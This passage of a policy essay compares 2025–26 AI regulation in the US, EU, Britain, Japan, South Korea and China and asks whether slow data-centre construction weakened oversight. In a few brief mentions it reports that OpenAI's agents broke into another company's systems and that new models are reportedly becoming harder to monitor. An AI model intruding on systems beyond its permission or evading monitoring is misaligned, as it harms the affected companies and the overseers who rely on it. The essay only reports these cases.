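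Lobbying by Sacks, Musk and Zuckerberg helps explain the timing of the cancellation, but the industry was divided. Axios found that technology companies broadly supported testing, and xAI had agreed to government tests only weeks before Musk's conversation with the president. By September, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic wanted more restraint than Trump would accept. Lobbyists also failed to save the ban on state AI laws, which lost by 98 votes.

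Neither explanation accounts for the tightening in 2026. The best explanation for the June order is alarm at what new models could do to computer systems. Sheehan writes that the order aimed to reduce risks from models such as Anthropic's Mythos, which has extraordinary abilities in cybersecurity. The order's content fits this account closely, since its criteria for models cover only cyber abilities and leave out biological weapons. It also gives the Treasury a leading role, which is odd for a cybersecurity programme but makes sense if banks were among those most worried. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly belonged to a White House faction that wanted Trump to sign.

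Politicians had more reason to act after July, when OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. Two months later, the Senate draft was reported and the accord was signed.

Public opinion probably mattered too, though the evidence is less direct. Days before the cancelled ceremony, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures from Trump's movement asked him to make testing mandatory. Axios described Trump as balancing light regulation against growing hostility to AI, including in his own party. In October, the pollster AP-NORC published a survey titled *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. Trump signed the accord five weeks before the midterm elections. A voluntary agreement would have let him answer worried voters without imposing rules he dislikes, but the timing alone doesn't prove that this was his reason.

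### Forced, pushed or excused?

The strongest argument that slow construction *forced* the United States to loosen AI oversight begins with the time other remedies take. Congress did not pass a major permitting law until December 2026, and new power lines will take years. If the next two years decide the AI race, a president can't build enough in time to secure a safer lead, but he can drop a rule in a day. Trump also refused to impose binding duties on developers even after serious accidents.

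Slow construction did not force the US government to weaken AI oversight. Biden faced the same delays in connecting data centres to the grid as Trump did, but chose stricter oversight. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, before he had tried to speed up construction. Members of both parties then drafted binding rules while data centres were still waiting for power.

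A *push* is harder to rule out. Sacks and the others who wrote the Action Plan thought that slow growth in energy supply threatened American dominance. Anyone who believes that has less patience for other delays, including a 90-day test, and may object to the test without mentioning electricity. On this view, the power shortage weakened oversight, but alarm about cyberattacks had a stronger effect in the other direction. Without the shortage, Trump might have signed the May draft or made its tests mandatory.

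Nobody can observe what he would have done without the construction delays. But no official says in any of the documents that the delays changed his or her mind about AI rules, and oversight tightened while power was still scarce. If the delays created pressure to weaken oversight, it was too weak to leave visible evidence.

The *excuse* explanation is the strongest, at least for the loosening of 2025 and the cancelled order. Trump and Sacks opposed regulation in general, and they attacked rules on discrimination as well as rules that might slow developers down. In November 2025 Trump wanted to override state laws because China would otherwise catch up, and in May 2026 he cancelled the vetting order because America was ahead. These statements are compatible, since a leader can fear losing its lead. But the argument supports less regulation whether China is close behind or far behind, so it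 cannot be what decides the matter.

Even if the race with China was an excuse, Trump and Sacks may sincerely believe that rules would give China the lead. If that belief influenced them, it supports the general argument that fear of a rival weakens oversight. The American record offers almost no support for the narrower argument about construction, because officials seldom cited slow construction even as an excuse.

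## AI oversight in Europe, East Asia and China

The record of 2025 and 2026 does not fit well with the idea that slow construction leads governments to loosen AI oversight. If it did, slow builders should have loosened oversight more than fast ones. The European Union, which includes Germany, the slowest builder of the ten countries in the Carnegie Endowment's comparison of data centres, postponed some of its AI rules but began to enforce those on the most capable models. Japan builds chip factories quickly, and its AI law carries no penalties. China adds power supply faster than any other country and has some of the world's heaviest AI rules.

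### The EU's digital omnibus

The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024, and its rules apply in stages. It bans a few uses of AI and places strict duties on the makers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or AI that keeps a lift safe. Developers of general-purpose models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have separate duties, and those with the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks.

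In November 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed to simplify the Act through an amending law called the digital omnibus. The European Parliament approved the final text in June 2026, and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted it on 29 June. The omnibus, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk rules would otherwise have applied.

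| Part of the AI Act | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside products, such as lifts and toys | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Hidden marks in AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties of general-purpose model developers | 2 August 2025 | unchanged |
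| The Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | unchanged |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent | none | 2 December 2026 |

The delay will still have effects after 2027, because the high-risk rules don't apply to systems already on the market when they take effect, unless the maker significantly changes the design. A company that starts selling hiring software to private employers in November 2027 can keep selling the same version for years without complying with the rules. The omnibus also weakens a duty to train staff. Companies must now take measures to help employees who work with AI learn about it, but no longer have to ensure that they know enough.

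Legislators give their reasons in 47 numbered paragraphs at the start of the law. They write that the technical standards telling companies how to comply were late, as were the national authorities that will supervise those companies. This made compliance a heavier burden than expected, and keeping the original date would have risked "a significant increase in implementation costs". None of the paragraphs gives slow construction of data centres, power stations or fabs as a reason.

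There is good evidence that the authorities were late. Member states had until August 2025 to name their contact point for supervision to the Commission. By March 2026 only eight of the 27 had done so, according to a parliamentary briefing cited in Yicai's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). European governments loosened AI oversight partly because they were slow to set up the oversight itself.

The choice of which companies to relieve also counts against the argument that slow construction leads to weaker oversight. A shortage of data centres hurts developers of large models most, yet the omnibus left their main duties unchanged. Most of the relief went to makers and users of hiring software, lifts and similar products, who need comparatively little compute.

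A broader fear of falling behind probably did contribute to the omnibus. In the Council of the EU's statement on the final vote, *Artificial Intelligence*, the Cypriot minister Marilena Raouna calls the law a step "towards a more competitive European Union". The statement traces the EU's simplification drive to a 2024 report on competitiveness by Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank. Draghi complained about expensive energy and slow permits as well as burdensome regulation, so slow construction was one part of that broader fear.

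If power shortages had been an important reason for the delay, the member states with the worst shortages should have been most in favour of it. Germany did call for the high-risk rules to start a year late, but so did France, which exports more electricity than any other country in Europe. Sweden has plentiful hydropower in the north, yet its prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, asked for a pause in June 2025, months before the Commission's proposal, because he found the rules confusing and the standards were missing. France and Sweden both had electricity to spare, although three governments are too few to prove anything.

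Parliament was divided over how much to simplify. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* reports that the liberal Renew group and several groups further to the right thought the law did not go far enough. The Greens and the Left said the EU had "yielded to blackmail". They probably meant pressure from American technology companies and President Trump, who had threatened tariffs on countries that regulate those companies. That pressure is another possible cause of the delay, unrelated to how fast Europe builds.

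### Enforcing the rules on models

The EU tightened its oversight of general-purpose models while it was postponing its high-risk rules. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate a model, restrict its sale in the EU and fine its developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of €600 million. No American federal agency has comparable powers over AI models.

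The Commission's AI Office was quick to use its powers. It sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such developers in the EU, found the office's approach before August "very cooperative". The office has since opened a channel for whistleblowers and appointed a scientific adviser to help test models.

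In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had recently had, where these had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), published by the campaign group Future of Life Institute, reported these questions.

The effect of this oversight is less certain. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Three campaign groups and several researchers complained in an open letter that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and that the EU can't yet check developers' claims about compute or test results. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through Parliament, said the EU had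 learned from a company blog post that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face.

European officials have warned that fierce competition is pushing powerful models onto the market without enough testing, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. They concluded that more countries should adopt common rules, and in November they renewed their campaign for a global agreement. Europe has good reason to want one because it is far behind in compute, and common rules would also slow down the countries ahead of it.

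### Faster permits for European data centres

The European Commission gave Europe's lack of data centres as a main reason for its *Cloud and AI Development Act*, which it proposed on 3 June 2026, and wrote that limited capacity "poses a significant threat" to the EU's ability to adopt AI. European companies have to send important work to foreign cloud providers, and three companies from outside the EU control more than 70 per cent of the European cloud market. All the major publicly reported AI data centres in Europe combined appear to have less computing power than Amazon's site for Anthropic in Indiana, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues.

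The Commission wants to triple the EU's data centre capacity in five to seven years, which requires growth of

3^(1/7) − 1 = 17 per cent to 3^(1/5) − 1 = 25 per cent a year.

Its main tool is the "acceleration zone". A member state would choose an area, carry out the environmental and planning assessments for all of it, and issue one basic permit in advance. Developers there would need further permits only for whatever the basic one did not cover. Officials would have to finish permitting within 12 months of receiving a complete application. Outside the zones, projects that the Commission considers strategic would get their permits within 18 months, according to the law firm Arthur Cox.

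The basic permit does not include a connection to the grid, which is often the slowest step. Germany's estimated 42 months in the Carnegie model begin once a project has its main permits. If permits took the full 12 months and the developer could not start anything else in the meantime, a German data centre would open after

12 + 42 = 54 months.

The time limit could prevent very long permitting disputes, but it would not by itself make construction in Germany fast. The Commission also asks member states to estimate each zone's future electricity demand so that grid companies can start building early, which may matter more in the long run.

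None of this is law yet. The European Parliament's research service (EPRS) still described the act as a proposal in *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), updated on 18 November. Arthur Cox expects Parliament and the Council to adopt it in 2027 or 2028 at the earliest.

The Commission treated slow construction as a reason to change construction rules, as the White House had done in its AI Action Plan. The Commission wrote that the proposal "reinforces key objectives of the AI Act", and it did not argue that Europe builds too slowly to keep its AI rules, though the proposal was an obvious place to do so.

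### Britain's missing AI bill

In January 2025 the British government announced AI Growth Zones to speed up construction. Data centres in these zones get help with planning permission and priority for power. The first zone was at Culham in Oxfordshire, and others followed in north-east England, Wales and Scotland. The government later promised cheaper electricity to data centres in some zones where the grid has spare power.

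Over the same period, the government failed to introduce the AI law it had promised. Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, and the King repeated the plan more cautiously when he opened Parliament that July. Ministers first expected to publish a bill within months, but by late 2026 they had still not introduced one. The AI Security Institute, a government body with many skilled researchers, tests new models but relies on developers to give it access voluntarily.

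In February 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the bill because they wanted to stay close to the Trump administration and feared that regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. The second reason is more closely related to the argument about construction than anything in the EU's omnibus. A country that needs foreign companies to build its data centres may hesitate to regulate those companies, especially if slow grid connections already deter them.

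However, the reported fear was about investment in general. Britain had no binding rules on AI models under the previous government either, when few politicians were talking about electricity for AI. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said in 2023 that he would not rush to regulate. Disputes over copyright later complicated Labour's plans for a bill. Slow construction may have made ministers more cautious, but there is little sign that it stopped them passing a law.

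### Japan and South Korea

Japan is one of the fastest countries at building fabs. If fast construction made it easier for a country to adopt strict AI oversight, Japan should have been well placed to do so.

Japan's parliament passed its first general law on AI in May 2025, and it took full effect that September. Companies must cooperate with the government's AI policies, but they face no fines if they don't. When someone uses AI to violate people's rights, the government can investigate and give the company advice or guidance. It can also publicize the case to pressure the company. The law set up a headquarters under the prime minister to plan how Japan will develop and use AI.

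In early 2024 a group of politicians in Japan's governing Liberal Democratic Party drafted a much stricter proposal, with binding duties and penalties for developers of the most powerful models. The government chose a lighter law mainly because it thought Japan was using AI too little. In a government survey published in 2024, only 9 per cent of Japanese respondents had used generative AI, compared with 56 per cent in China. The government feared falling behind in AI use even though Japan could build chip factories quickly.

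South Korea chose a stricter law. Its National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and the act took effect on 22 January 2026. Companies must tell people when they are dealing with generative AI and label realistic fake images and recordings. Providers of "high-impact" AI, in fields such as health care, hiring and loans, must manage its risks and have a person oversee it. Developers that train a model with at least 10²⁶ calculations, the threshold Biden used in his 2023 order, must assess and reduce its risks and monitor it for accidents.

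South Korea's maximum fine is small, at 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government has promised not to impose any fines for at least the first year so that companies have time to adapt. The EU gave a similar reason for delaying its high-risk rules, but South Korea's duties already apply.

South Korea builds fabs quickly but data centres slowly, so it is hard to classify as a fast or slow builder. Phillips-Robins and colleagues found no major publicly known concentration of AI chips operating in the country. Data centres are probably the better measure for AI, because South Korea can export the chips its fabs make but can't run them at home without power. By that measure, it is a slow builder that tightened its AI oversight.

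### How China tests AI models

China began to regulate recommendation algorithms in 2021 and then deepfakes. Its most important AI rules apply to generative AI, and they took effect in August 2023, nine months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public must go through several steps:

1. It checks its training data and removes sources that contain too much illegal or politically forbidden material.
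2. It writes a bank of test questions. A technical standard published in 2024 requires at least 2,000 of them, covering 31 kinds of risk.
3. It puts a sample of the questions to its model. At least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. The model can't pass by refusing everything, because it may refuse no more than 5 per cent of a separate set of harmless questions.
4. It registers the model with the internet regulator and hands over its results. Officials may then test the model themselves.
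5. It waits for approval before it releases the model to the public.

Some of the questions cover "incitement to subvert state power" and others cover age discrimination, according to Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment. He reports that some companies at first waited several months for an answer. Others looked at the requirements, gave up on generative AI and turned to industrial uses of AI.

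Since September 2025, China has also required companies to put visible labels on AI-generated content and hidden marks in the files. Officials' concerns now include psychological harm to users and jobs lost to AI. Sheehan calls China's regulations the most extensive and burdensome in the world over the past four years, and far more demanding than either version of Trump's vetting order.

Chinese developers largely caught up with American ones during those years. When the generative AI rules took effect, the best Chinese models were far behind and the gap looked likely to widen. Around the start of 2025, DeepSeek released models that could compete with leading American ones and needed less computing power, and American technology companies lost hundreds of billions of dollars in market value. American developers have since regained some of their advantage, which Sheehan attributes to their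 greater capital and compute.

He does not credit the rules with China's progress. In his view, researchers, money and computing power matter far more than regulation, and China trains more top AI researchers than any other country. His evidence shows that a country can catch up under heavy rules, but the rules may still have slowed China down, since nobody knows what the companies that abandoned generative AI would have built.

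The design of the rules helped limit the burden on developers. China issued narrow regulations one at a time and left many details to technical standards, which companies and researchers helped write. Officials who had known little about algorithms in 2022 learned from years of meetings with developers, and enforcement became quicker and more reasonable. The final 2023 rules also exempt models that a company doesn't offer to the public, which an earlier draft didn't clearly do, so a Chinese developer can keep training and using its next model while it waits for approval of the last one.

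### Does censorship count as safety oversight?

China's system is formally the strictest kind of AI oversight. A developer must test its model, disclose the results and wait for permission, and officials can block the release.

Officials wrote China's 2023 rules mainly to keep chatbots from producing content that violates the country's controls on information. Many of the 31 risks listed in the 2024 standard are political, and most of the others concern discrimination, privacy, business secrets or unreliable answers. The standard also mentions biological weapons and AI that deceives people or copies itself as dangers companies should keep in mind, but it does not require tests for them.

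A 90 per cent pass mark makes sense for keeping offensive answers rare, but it would be far too low for preventing catastrophes. Suppose a model refuses to explain how to make a biological weapon nine times out of ten, and each attempt is independent. Someone who asks ten times gets at least one answer with a probability of

1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65 per cent.

The Chinese rules are good evidence about the burden of oversight, because a test takes up a developer's time whether it concerns subversion or biological weapons. They are much weaker evidence of how well China guards against dangerous AI. However, Chinese officials already examine every public chatbot, and with those skills and procedures they could add tests for weapons or cyberattacks more easily than a government starting from nothing.

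In 2023 China was behind in AI despite building so fast. If falling behind forced governments to loosen oversight, China should have been among the first to do so. It softened its draft rules that year but kept the approval system. Supporters of the argument about construction might reply that fast building lets China keep heavy rules, but that doesn't explain why it kept them while it was behind. One reason may be that the Communist Party values control over information more than speed. Another may be that, as Rendall and colleagues judge, China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

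### What the comparison can tell

The table compares each country's construction speed with what happened to its AI oversight. In the Carnegie model, data centre times run from approval to first operation.

| | Construction speed | AI oversight in 2025 and 2026 | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, under EU rules | slow: 42 months for a data centre | high-risk rules postponed, rules on models enforced | mixed |
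| South Korea | slow for data centres (40 months), fast for fabs | binding law in force, fines suspended | tighter |
| Britain | fairly slow: 34 months | promised bill not introduced | little change |
| United States | fast for data centres (24 months), slow for fabs | federal duties repealed, then voluntary testing | looser, then slightly tighter |
| Japan | fast for fabs | first AI law, without penalties | slightly tighter |
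| China | fastest for power supply | existing approval system, new labelling rules | tighter |

Among the four democracies with available data centre construction times, slower builders have stricter national rules on AI models, which is nearly the reverse of what premise 5 predicts. Germany is the slowest and has binding rules with large fines. South Korea is the next slowest, and its fines are small and suspended. Britain and the United States build faster and have no binding national rules on models.

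This could easily be a coincidence. If Britain and the United States count as equally lenient, there are 12 ways to distribute the four levels of strictness among the four countries, and only one of them produces exactly this order. The probability of getting it by chance is therefore

1 ÷ 12 = 8 per cent,

and the true probability of a striking but meaningless pattern is higher, because other ways of measuring speed or strictness would have produced other orders. If power supply or fabs replaced data centres in the comparison, South Korea and the United States would change places.

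The comparison also measures how strict the rules are more than how they changed. A country with strict rules might still be loosening them because of slow construction. The EU's omnibus does loosen strict rules, but for other reasons.

Other differences between the countries could explain their rules just as well. The United States is home to most of the leading AI developers, so it has more companies lobbying against regulation and more to lose from it. The EU has few such developers, and its rules on models fall mostly on foreign companies. In 2023 France and Germany, which each had a promising AI start-up, resisted binding rules on general-purpose models while the EU was negotiating the AI Act. A country whose voters and courts expect thorough reviews may also have both slow permits and strict AI rules without either causing the other.

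A comparison of six cases can't show which cause mattered when there are at least six plausible ones. The EU's 27 members share a single AI Act however fast they build, so they don't add 27 independent cases. American states offer a better test, because they can pass their own AI laws and data centres wait far longer for power in some states than in others. A researcher could follow the states over several years and see whether legislators weaken their AI bills when the local wait for a grid connection gets longer.
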